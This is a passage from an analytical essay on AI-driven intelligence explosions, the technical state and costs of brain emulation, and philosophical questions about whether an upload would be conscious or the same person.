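In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for this bottleneck in data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They estimated how easily research labour could replace computing power, an elasticity like the one Nordhaus used for the whole economy. In their main model the two were good substitutes, so compute need not prevent an explosion. Their second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that model the elasticity was close to zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

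The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and that better methods might let them extrapolate further. TasteVal gives this reply some support, because a researcher who needs half as much computing can run twice as many projects on the same chips. But each of its experiments used only one chip, and a technique that works at that scale can fail in a model trained on many thousands of chips.

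Training takes time as well as chips, and the longest runs last three months or more. Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much this would help.

### The work that is left for people

Some research tasks are hard to specify or score, and these may be the last that AI learns to do. If one-tenth of the work still takes people as long as before, research can't become more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

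That limit rises when AI learns to do some of the remaining work. If the share left for people falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others finding that sufficiently rapid automation of both software and hardware research could produce an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they know of no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much these would slow research down. I would give this objection more weight than the lack of inventions in TasteVal, because even very efficient experimentation can be wasted on the wrong problem.

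### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Like Bloom and colleagues, he stresses that ideas get harder to find. Chip makers, for example, eventually needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep Moore's law going. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. He concludes that Chalmers and Bostrom have not given enough evidence to overcome these doubts.

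This is a strong objection to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But diminishing returns alone don't rule one out, because the r model already includes them. Even when r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Progress still accelerates because the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

Thorstad's example of chips is encouraging for believers in a singularity. Over about four decades, the chip industry achieved roughly 20 doublings while its research effort doubled only about four times. This implies that r, the number of doublings in output per doubling of research effort, was around 5. There was no explosion because better chips did not themselves supply more engineers. If AI systems could do AI research, better systems would add to the research effort.

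His point about performance is harder to answer. Doubling the number of copies of a mediocre researcher may help less than having one better researcher, and software efficiency could keep doubling while research ability rose slowly. TasteVal's final scores, which have not accelerated, are consistent with this worry. METR's estimate is evidence against it, since benchmark performance at Anthropic seems to be improving faster. Neither result establishes what would happen after full automation.

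### Faster AI research and a faster economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to change how they work. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, since replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until they redesigned the whole factory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

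AI companies are unusual in that their work is mostly digital, they understand the technology, and they can start using a new model in their own research almost as soon as it is ready. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories need not do much to stop AI from speeding up its own development, unless AI companies need the revenue to buy chips or practical experience that only customers can provide.

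Slow adoption is a much better objection to explosive economic growth. If AI did half of the economy's work instantly and at no cost, while the other half went no faster and the two halves couldn't replace each other, output could at most double. Doubling over twenty years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. That would be extraordinary by modern standards, but far below the 20% a year that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity.

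Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms, and therefore at AI research, without improving as quickly at most of the work people pay for. Feedback on code is quick, whereas a business may wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

AI could also speed up its own development through economic growth. If AI raises output, companies will have more money for chips and data, which could relieve the shortages that hold research back. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, so this feedback loop would be much slower than one that runs through software alone.

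Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that even superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology in general. Like Amodei, they expect experiments to take time. Manufacturers would also need supplies of specialised materials, and regulators would need time to approve new products. AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients.

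## How close is brain emulation, and how much can AI speed it up?

Brain emulation depends heavily on slow physical work of this kind. Nobody has emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons. Researchers can now map small brains completely, and AI has made the mapping much cheaper. But they can't yet record everything that even a small brain does, or reproduce how it learns.

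### Recording, mapping and modelling

Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three steps. Researchers first record how neurons behave in a living animal. They then kill the animal, preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice through an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one slice to the next to produce a map of the connections. Finally, the researchers build a computer model with the connections in the map and adjust it until its neurons behave like the recorded ones.

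Recording neural activity is the furthest behind. Neurons in most animals signal mainly through spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. No one has recorded single spikes from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most large recordings use calcium imaging, in which researchers genetically modify neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. The glow usually changes too slowly to show each spike. Electrodes detect single spikes, but only from a few thousand nearby neurons at most. Researchers have used a newer method, voltage imaging, to film about a quarter to a third of a young zebrafish's neurons 200 times a second, but only in one fish.

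The table shows how far each step had come in five species by September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest recording of single neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About half of them | Complete | 136 neurons, with a body that crawls |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 70–80%, once a second | Imaged, but not fully checked | Single circuits |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Upper third of the brain, about ten times a second | Complete | 127,400 simplified neurons |
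| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million, twice a second | 1 mm³, or 0.2% | Small regions of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 | 1 mm³, or under 0.0001% | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

Mapping has improved much faster. The first map of the worm took 15 years and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. That is still far too expensive for large brains, because mapping one human brain at that price would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), calculates that for a whole-brain map to cost about $1 billion, the price must fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. Mammals' neurons are also harder to trace. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check the software's tracing of a fly neuron, but can need 40 hours or more for a mouse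 neuron.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 counting neighbouring fields. Such a small field might speed up considerably with more money. But *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of their findings, identifies the main barrier as a lack of experimental data rather than of hardware or algorithms.

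### Why is there still no digital worm?

Critics of emulation often point out that neuroscientists have had a wiring map of the worm since 1986 and still can't emulate it. Schons answers that neuroscientists lack data on what the worm's neurons do. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second and bends its body into loops, so software loses track of the neurons. The best recordings capture half the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one moving freely.

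This explanation is reasonable, but the worm also provides evidence that a wiring map alone is not enough. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated individual neurons and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not follow the routes expected from the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, a class of these chemicals, and no model yet includes them.

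Wiring also varies a lot for such a simple animal. As many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A model of a typical worm could leave out many of these differences, but an upload of a particular worm would presumably have to reproduce them.

The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, appeared in 2024. It connects 136 simulated neurons to a body with 96 muscles, which zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour rather than a digital copy of the whole nervous system.

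Another approach is to use machine learning to predict the worm's neural activity directly from past recordings. Simeon and colleagues trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. More data could improve the predictions, but extending them to 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

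The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal whose brain has been completely mapped. In 2024 the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues used that map to build a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical that the first neuron probably releases determines whether it excites or inhibits the second.

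Shiu's team adjusted only one number, which scales the strength of every connection in the model. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons produced a realistic response in a neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts. The model then agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is impressive evidence of how much a wiring map can reveal about simple behaviour. But the model can't learn, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them.

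In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a simulated fly that walked around, cleaned itself and ate slices of banana. "We've uploaded a fruit fly," wrote its chief executive, Michael Andregg. The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

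1. Virtual food or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through the other neurons.
3. Software reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn left".
4. A separate model of the fly's body carries out the instructions, which changes what the fly senses next.

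Eon's engineers chose the conversions between brain and body by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily". The visual activity shown in the video had little effect on what the fly did. Hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing, and Eon said the work did not prove structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

The brain model didn't compute the leg movements either. It could send a signal to walk forward, but controllers trained to imitate real flies turned that signal into steps. A living fly does this with thousands of neurons in its nerve cord, none of which Eon simulated. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a simple script would have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

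Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. According to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton's team attached a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that translated signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so realistic walking in such a system is not evidence that the connectome is doing its normal job. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus, said that a random network might have worked in Eon's fly too. Shiu partly agreed, accepting that Eon's fly was not "a full blown copy of a fly".

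Criticism also came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the right test is whether activity inside the model matches activity inside a real fly, including when the fly isn't performing a task. The foundation also asks whether the model contains a particular fly's memories, and by that standard Eon's fly was a generic model.

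Shiu also wrote the field's main report with four others, and its web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), discloses that he owns shares in Eon. This is a reason to be careful with the report's optimism about flies, although it came out before the video and plainly describes the limits of Shiu's model.

Later research has begun to fill some of the gaps. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses a map that includes the nerve cord and doesn't train the network to produce the behaviour. Emulating a particular fly is a separate problem. Research cited in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) found that two reconstructions of the fly's internal compass can differ about as much as two flies do. If mapping errors are as large as the differences between individuals, we can't reliably tell which individual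 a map came from.

### Scaling up to a human brain

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 mm³. To trace the thinnest branches of its neurons, researchers need images in which each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, is about 10 nanometres across. A cubic millimetre contains 10^15 such voxels, so the whole brain contains 5 × 10^17. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 10^18 bytes, or one exabyte (the web edition gives half that figure). A human brain is about 2,400 times larger and would need about 2.4 zettabytes, enough to fill 2.4 billion one-terabyte drives.

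Imaging is also slow. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain, or 100 microscope-years. At the same speed, a human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years.

Expansion microscopy could eventually be quicker. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells to as much as 20 times its original size, which makes synapses large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one system that imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, and another that records voxels about 56 times as fast but not yet in enough detail to trace every neuron. The table extrapolates from these figures, assuming that the microscopes run continuously.

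| Method | Mouse (microscope-years) | Human (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes, 2023 estimate | 100 | 240,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, detailed system | 370 | 890,000 |
| The same detail at the faster system's speed | 7 | 16,000 |

These are rough estimates, and nobody has built the system in the last row. If someone did, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. That would be a large industrial project, but light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes, and a government or a big technology company could probably afford it.

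Running the emulation would also take a lot of hardware. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 graphics processors, and a human brain about 20,000. The main difficulty is storing and moving data rather than calculation. A human emulation would need one to three petabytes of memory, which would fill the memory of 12,500 to 37,500 processors with 80 gigabytes each. These figures are rough too, and they would rise if each synapse had to store extra information for learning.

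In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 processors at 1/120 of normal speed. They estimated the wiring from a scan of one team member's brain that was far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation did not contain anyone's actual connections. It also gave each neuron only 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

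Hanson's scenario, in which uploaded lawyers copy themselves until wages collapse, depends on the cost of hardware. If each processor cost $2 an hour, an emulation on 20,000 of them would cost $40,000 an hour to run at normal speed. Hiring the original lawyer would be much cheaper, so the scenario would require computing to become hundreds of times cheaper or emulations to become much more efficient.

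### A brain that can't form memories

A wiring map records a brain's connections at a single moment, but a living brain keeps changing them. When you hear a new colleague's name, you may hold it in mind for a few seconds through continuing activity among your neurons, and a model with fixed connections could do the same. To remember the name next week, your brain has to strengthen some synapses, weaken others, and perhaps grow new ones. A model without rules for making these changes will lose the name when the activity stops.

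A model with fixed connections might still remember its childhood, if those memories are stored in the connections that researchers copied. It would resemble Henry Molaison, an American who lost most of his ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953. Molaison could still hold a conversation and, unlike the model, could improve at new physical skills with practice.

To let an emulation learn, researchers would need to know how each type of synapse changes over seconds, hours and weeks. These changes depend on the timing of spikes and on which molecules are present. Electron microscope images show the shape and position of a synapse but reveal little about its molecules. Imaging also destroys the tissue, so nobody can compare the same synapse before and after the animal learns. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to study, but they may not behave as they would in a brain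 that sleeps, gets stressed and responds to hormones.

Some researchers hope to work out how a neuron behaves from the molecules in preserved tissue, the subject of *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026). Expansion microscopy can help by letting them label particular proteins, so far more than 20 in one specimen. They don't yet know which proteins matter, or whether 20 is enough. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave like the original person at first and then gradually become less like them, much as long-term use of a drug can change someone's mood and memory.

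### What AI speeds up

AI has helped most with tracing neurons and correcting the traces. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading would cost $7–21 billion, at least 96% of the total. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that was trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons and rejects joins that would produce an unrealistic shape. It reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives neurons distinctive combinations of proteins so that software can tell them apart by colour. Schons concluded from these advances and expansion microscopy that a team could now map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

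But even if proofreading became free, the $200–300 million cost of imaging would remain.

AI is also useful for building models. Claude wrote some of the code and produced some of the figures for *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. AI systems could also help researchers learn more from each animal if the experimental judgement they showed in TasteVal carries over to neuroscience.

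AI might contribute most by learning how a brain's structure determines its function. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't image single neurons more than about 1.5 millimetres below the surface, and researchers have no prospect of recording a whole mammal's brain neuron by neuron. They could instead record and map the brains of thousands of small animals, train an AI system to predict activity from structure, and then apply it to a map of a mammal's brain. This approach is promising but mostly untested. Google researchers trained a model on about an hour and a half of recordings from one zebrafish, and it did poorly at predicting activity far ahead. Adding data from two other fish didn't help. Better algorithms may get more out of the same data, but researchers would still have to collect that data.

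### What still takes time

Other steps depend on chemistry and biology. Gels need time to set and swell, and stains need time to soak in. Neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature. To find out whether a model learns as a mouse does, researchers have to wait for real mice to learn. They can run many of these steps in parallel if they have enough money, but that doesn't make any single step shorter.

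Researchers would also have to be very cautious, because scanning destroys the brain. If they scanned a person and then discovered that they should have measured another protein, they could not scan that brain again. They would almost certainly want to emulate at least one mouse successfully before scanning a person.

If AGI arrived tomorrow and funding were unlimited, researchers would still have to work out the learning rules, test the whole process on mice, and then prepare and image a human brain, mostly in that order. The minimum times for these steps add up to roughly six months if everything works on the first attempt, and more realistically to a year or longer. This estimate is a lower limit, since neuroscientists have not yet emulated a worm and should expect surprises.

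A superintelligent AI might invent a much better scanner, such as Kurzweil's brain-scanning robots. But any scanner would have to collect petabytes of information from structures a few nanometres across, deep inside the brain, without damaging them. That may be impossible even for a superintelligent AI.

Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, in the next three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic forecast is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he says the mouse could easily take ten years longer, and the human 20 to 50.

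Even the dates for humans refer to a generic brain built from many people's data, not a particular person with their own memories. Schons calls the transfer of a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder". For someone who hopes to be uploaded, the late 2040s is therefore an optimistic date for an earlier milestone, the emulation of a generic human brain.

### Preserved brains

Some people hope to have their brains preserved until the technology exists. The most relevant method is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Nectome planned to use. Technicians pump a chemical fixative through the blood vessels to lock proteins in place, add antifreeze, and cool the brain to a temperature at which it could last for centuries. The Brain Preservation Foundation, an American non-profit, awarded prizes for preserving a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. Electron microscope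 images had shown that the connections between neurons survived, but they couldn't show whether any memories did.

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Of those who responded, 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of their synapses. Respondents disagreed on which physical details matter and how small those details are. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could in theory extract memories from a well-preserved brain, and about the same chance that someone could build a successful emulation from one.

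Those figures are surprisingly high for an idea that many people regard as science fiction. Some of the researchers who ran the survey work on brain preservation, and neuroscientists who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond. Even so, the respondents didn't expect whole brain emulation soon, with median dates of 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans.

Schons's dates are much earlier, partly because he assumes generous funding and early success with small animals. He also knows the technology better than most neuroscientists, but people who specialise in an ambitious technology may be more optimistic about it. His forecast for small animals should be the first that can be checked. If nobody has convincingly emulated a fly or fish by the mid-2030s, his later dates will look much less plausible.

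### Chatbots of the dead

Some people have built chatbots that imitate the dead. After Roman Mazurenko died in Moscow in 2015, his friend Eugenia Kuyda trained a chatbot on thousands of lines of his text messages, and some of his friends found its replies uncannily like him. Kurzweil had a chatbot made from the writings of his father, who died in 1970.

AI imitations of living people can be quite accurate. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer a social survey as each person would. The model matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later.

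This is an achievement in simulation, but the researchers didn't measure anyone's brain. A language model can predict a person's opinions because opinions tend to be correlated and because it has learned from the writing of millions of other people.

A transcript of everything a person said over 70 years, at 16,000 words a day, would contain about 400 million words, or 2.5 gigabytes of text. An emulation of the same person's brain would need one to three petabytes of memory, roughly a million times as much. Not all of that information would distinguish one person from another, and much of it may have little to do with personality. But the transcript would leave out every memory that the person never mentioned.

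### Why language models tell us so little

Language models learned from text that already existed, but neuroscientists have to record and map each brain in a laboratory. One zebrafish project of this kind has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

The success of language models is weak evidence about when human brain emulation will arrive. Their developers didn't need to know how a brain is wired, so the models could have reached their present abilities whether emulation is ten years away or a hundred.

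Progress in AI has some indirect effect on brain emulation. Better AI will trace neurons and write code, and profits from AI could pay for microscopes. But investors may see less reason to fund emulation if ordinary AI can already do the intellectual work they once hoped to get from digital people.

Progress with small animals would be much more informative. Worms can learn to avoid a smell that they associate with harm. Researchers could scan and emulate one worm that had learned this and one that had not. If only the trained worm's emulation avoided the smell, they would have copied a memory from a brain to a computer for the first time.

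## Would an upload be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Copying a worm's memory in this way would be good evidence that emulation works, but it wouldn't show whether the emulated worm felt anything. The problem is more serious for people, because someone who pays for an upload hopes to wake up in it. Even if the upload matched every measurement of the original brain, that would not show that it was conscious or the same person.

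### Is the right organisation enough?

Functionalists think a brain has conscious experiences, such as seeing red, because of how its parts affect one another. If they are right, a computer that reproduced this pattern of interactions in enough detail would be conscious too.

Many people find it hard to imagine how silicon could feel anything. Chalmers replies that we have no idea how neurons could either, so this is no reason to favour neurons. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, supports functionalism with a thought experiment:

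1. A surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. The rest of your brain carries on as before.
2. The surgeon moves on to the neighbouring neurons and continues until your whole brain is silicon. At every stage you behave as you would have done anyway, and describe your experiences in the same words.
3. Suppose the silicon brain has no experiences. Yours must have either stopped suddenly or faded away.
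4. If they stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules, switched off a rich experience all at once. No known fundamental law of nature works like this.
5. If they faded, there was a stage at which you watched a basketball game, saw only pale pink, and sincerely described the players' uniforms as bright red. You were rational and paying attention, but wrong about nearly everything you were experiencing.
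6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so your experiences probably never went away.

This argument leaves open whether silicon would change what your experiences are like, perhaps by making red things look blue. Chalmers responds that if full replacement turned red into blue, then at some stage replacing no more than a tenth of your brain would change the colour enough that you would normally notice. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup and switch between the two. An apple would change colour while you stared at it, but you would notice nothing, because the rest of your brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible.

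### Does consciousness require life?

The philosopher John Searle, who thought consciousness was a biological feature of brains, imagined a different outcome for the operation. In a passage from 1992 that Chalmers quotes, the patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this panic, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would do in a contented patient, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the new thoughts to the chips. This is a good answer to Searle's story, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the patient would feel nothing at all, since there would then be no panic to explain.

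Another common objection is that a model of something isn't the thing itself. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, points out that a simulated hailstorm doesn't produce hail inside the forecasters' computers. Chalmers accepts this point about weather but notes that a simulated computer is a computer. Both examples are correct, but they don't settle whether consciousness is more like hail or computing.

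Seth's strongest objection is that the first step of the operation, replacing a neuron with a chip that does exactly the same thing, may be impossible. Some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products of their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement would seem to need a metabolism too. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth adds an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

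Chalmers had anticipated objections of this kind. His principle applies only to systems that reproduce the brain's organisation, so it could be true even if no silicon system could do so. But in that case it would give little reason to expect an upload to be conscious. A more useful reply is that programmers could include metabolism and nitric oxide in the emulation, though this would take more data and computing. Seth would answer that a model of metabolism doesn't keep anything alive. They would then disagree about whether metabolism matters only because it affects the brain's signals, or whether being alive is part of what makes a brain conscious.

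Seth favours the second possibility because a brain's first job is to keep its body alive, and he thinks emotions and moods are closely tied to that job. He also observes that everything most people agree is conscious is alive. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because until recently only living things could do anything very intelligent, so functionalists would expect the same pattern. Johannes Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Seth acknowledges that he holds a minority view and has no decisive argument for it.

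In an extract that Nautilus published from her book *Artificial You* (2019), Susan Schneider warns that chips might not support consciousness. If they don't, someone who used them to replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would end their own conscious life and leave behind an imitation that felt nothing. Schneider has suggested a test in which surgeons temporarily replace a small part of the brain with a chip and ask the patient whether anything is missing. If the patient noticed a loss, that would be useful evidence. But if the chip copied the neurons perfectly, the patient would report no change whether or not there had been one.

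Eric Schwitzgebel raises a related problem for Chalmers in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024). People who doubt that silicon can be conscious have no reason to trust what a partly silicon patient says about their experiences. Chalmers expects most people to stop doubting once they have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains who seem normal. He is probably right, but people would become just as confident if the patients felt nothing.

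### The original is still in the room

The right organisation might be enough to make an upload conscious but not enough to make it you. A twin identical to you down to the last molecule would have the same kinds of experiences as you, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not keep you alive.

In a hypothetical case, Maria goes to a clinic for a harmless brain scan. An hour later, an emulation of her brain wakes up in a robot body next door. It remembers making the appointment and believes it is Maria. Maria is still sitting by the scanner. If a nurse pricks her finger, she feels it and the copy doesn't.

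On the psychological-continuity view, a later person is you if their memories, character and intentions follow on from yours in the right way. Both candidates seem to qualify. But they can't both be Maria, because then they would be the same person as each other, and they are in different rooms having different thoughts. One solution is that Maria is whichever candidate continues her most closely. Here that is the woman by the scanner, who also has Maria's body. If the scan had destroyed her brain, the copy would have been the closest, and so would have been Maria.

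This solution makes the copy's identity depend on what happens to someone else. Suppose the clinic meant to destroy the original brain during the scan but did so only the next day. It is hard to see how killing the woman by the scanner could turn the copy next door into Maria.

On the bodily view, you survive only if your brain or your living body does. The philosopher Eric Olson, in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), questions whether a human being could move to a computer by transferring information. If the bodily view is right, Maria is the woman by the scanner, and destroying her brain would kill her, however good the copy was. The view has trouble with other cases, though. If surgeons moved Maria's brain into a new body, most people would say that she had gone with it, but someone who thinks we are whole animals may have to say that she stayed behind.

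Kurzweil's view is known as patternism. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern lasts although the water keeps changing, and he says our bodies likewise replace their molecules within weeks while their pattern persists. He exaggerates, since the DNA in most neurons lasts a lifetime, but bodies do replace most of their matter.

If Maria is simply a pattern, the copy with the same pattern should be Maria too. Kurzweil (2002) doesn't accept this conclusion. In *Who am I?*, he imagines waking up to the news that someone has copied him overnight and no longer needs his old body, and says he might "beg to differ".

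Schneider concludes that sharing a pattern can't be enough to make two people the same person. A patternist could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Maria has done so, while the copy simply appeared next door. But then the copy would not be Maria even if the scan had destroyed her, so this version of patternism no longer supports the claim that a person survives uploading by scan.

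Alternatively, a patternist could say that a person is like a novel, which exists in many copies at once. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way. This view is consistent, but it would probably not console Maria much if the clinic offered to destroy its spare copy of her.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what we should care about. He imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a patient's brain into two bodies, each of which wakes up with the patient's memories and character. The two can't both be identical to the patient, for the same reason that Maria and the copy can't both be Maria. But the patient would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it would be strange if the success of both amounted to death. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity is what matters,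 and that one person can have it with two later people.

Parfit did not discuss uploading, but he thought that a machine that destroyed him and built an exact replica would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though the replica wouldn't be him. If the same applies to uploads, Maria would lose little by dying after the scan. Most people in Maria's position would find this very hard to believe. Parfit's view also leaves practical questions open, such as why only the woman by the scanner should keep Maria's flat and savings if the copy has everything that matters.

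### Replacing the brain gradually

Now suppose the clinic replaces 1% of Maria's brain with silicon each month. After one month, she is surely still Maria. Each later replacement seems no more dangerous than the first, so she should still be Maria after 100 months. Anyone who disagrees has to say either that one small replacement killed her or that she died by degrees. Chalmers points out that the brain's ordinary turnover of matter would then raise the same worry about all of us.

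He then imagines speeding up the process from years to hours, minutes and seconds. There is no obvious speed at which it becomes fatal. At the limit, the clinic destroys the whole brain and replaces it all at once, which suggests that people could survive a destructive scan as well.

Maria's harmless scan suggests the opposite. The copy next door didn't seem to be her, and destroying her brain wouldn't seem to make it her. One of these arguments must be wrong. Chalmers thinks pessimists can best reply that the intermediate stages matter, because each partly replaced brain passes Maria's identity on to the next. He thinks optimists can best reply that the harmless scan is like Parfit's divided brain, and that Maria survives as both people.

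In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) reject the idea that gradual replacement preserves identity while destructive scanning doesn't. In 2002 Kurzweil also thought the two were equivalent, but he came to the gloomier conclusion that if copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him, so would gradual replacement. Since his body was already replacing its matter, he wondered whether he was constantly turning into someone else.

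Bauer (2025) writes in *The Problem of Smith* that Kurzweil now says a copy probably isn't you but that you would survive gradual replacement. Bauer, a philosopher and theologian, objects that both procedures preserve the pattern, so identity must depend on something more, which he believes is the soul. The objection is fair, but the additional factor need not be a soul, since an unbroken stream of consciousness or a continuous physical path would also distinguish gradual replacement from copying.

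The table shows what each view implies about Maria, assuming that uploads are conscious.

| View | Harmless scan | Scan that destroys the brain | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest psychological continuer | Maria is the original | Maria survives as the copy | Maria survives |
| Bodily view | Maria is the original | Maria dies | Maria dies, at the latest when no living brain or body is left |
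| Simple patternism | Both are Maria | Maria survives | Maria survives |
| Patternism with a continuous path | Maria is the original | Maria dies | Maria survives if the new parts stay in place |
| Parfit's view | The copy isn't Maria but has what matters | About as good as survival | About as good as survival |

Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading but says he would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual replacement. However, nobody can build a device that perfectly replaces even one neuron, and replacing a whole human brain in 100 months would require replacing about 330 neurons every second.

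Even the harmless scan might be impossible. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, considers it an open scientific question whether quantum mechanics limits how accurately anyone could copy a living brain. If such a limit affected details that matter to a person's identity, Maria's problem would never arise in practice, but an accurate upload would also be impossible.

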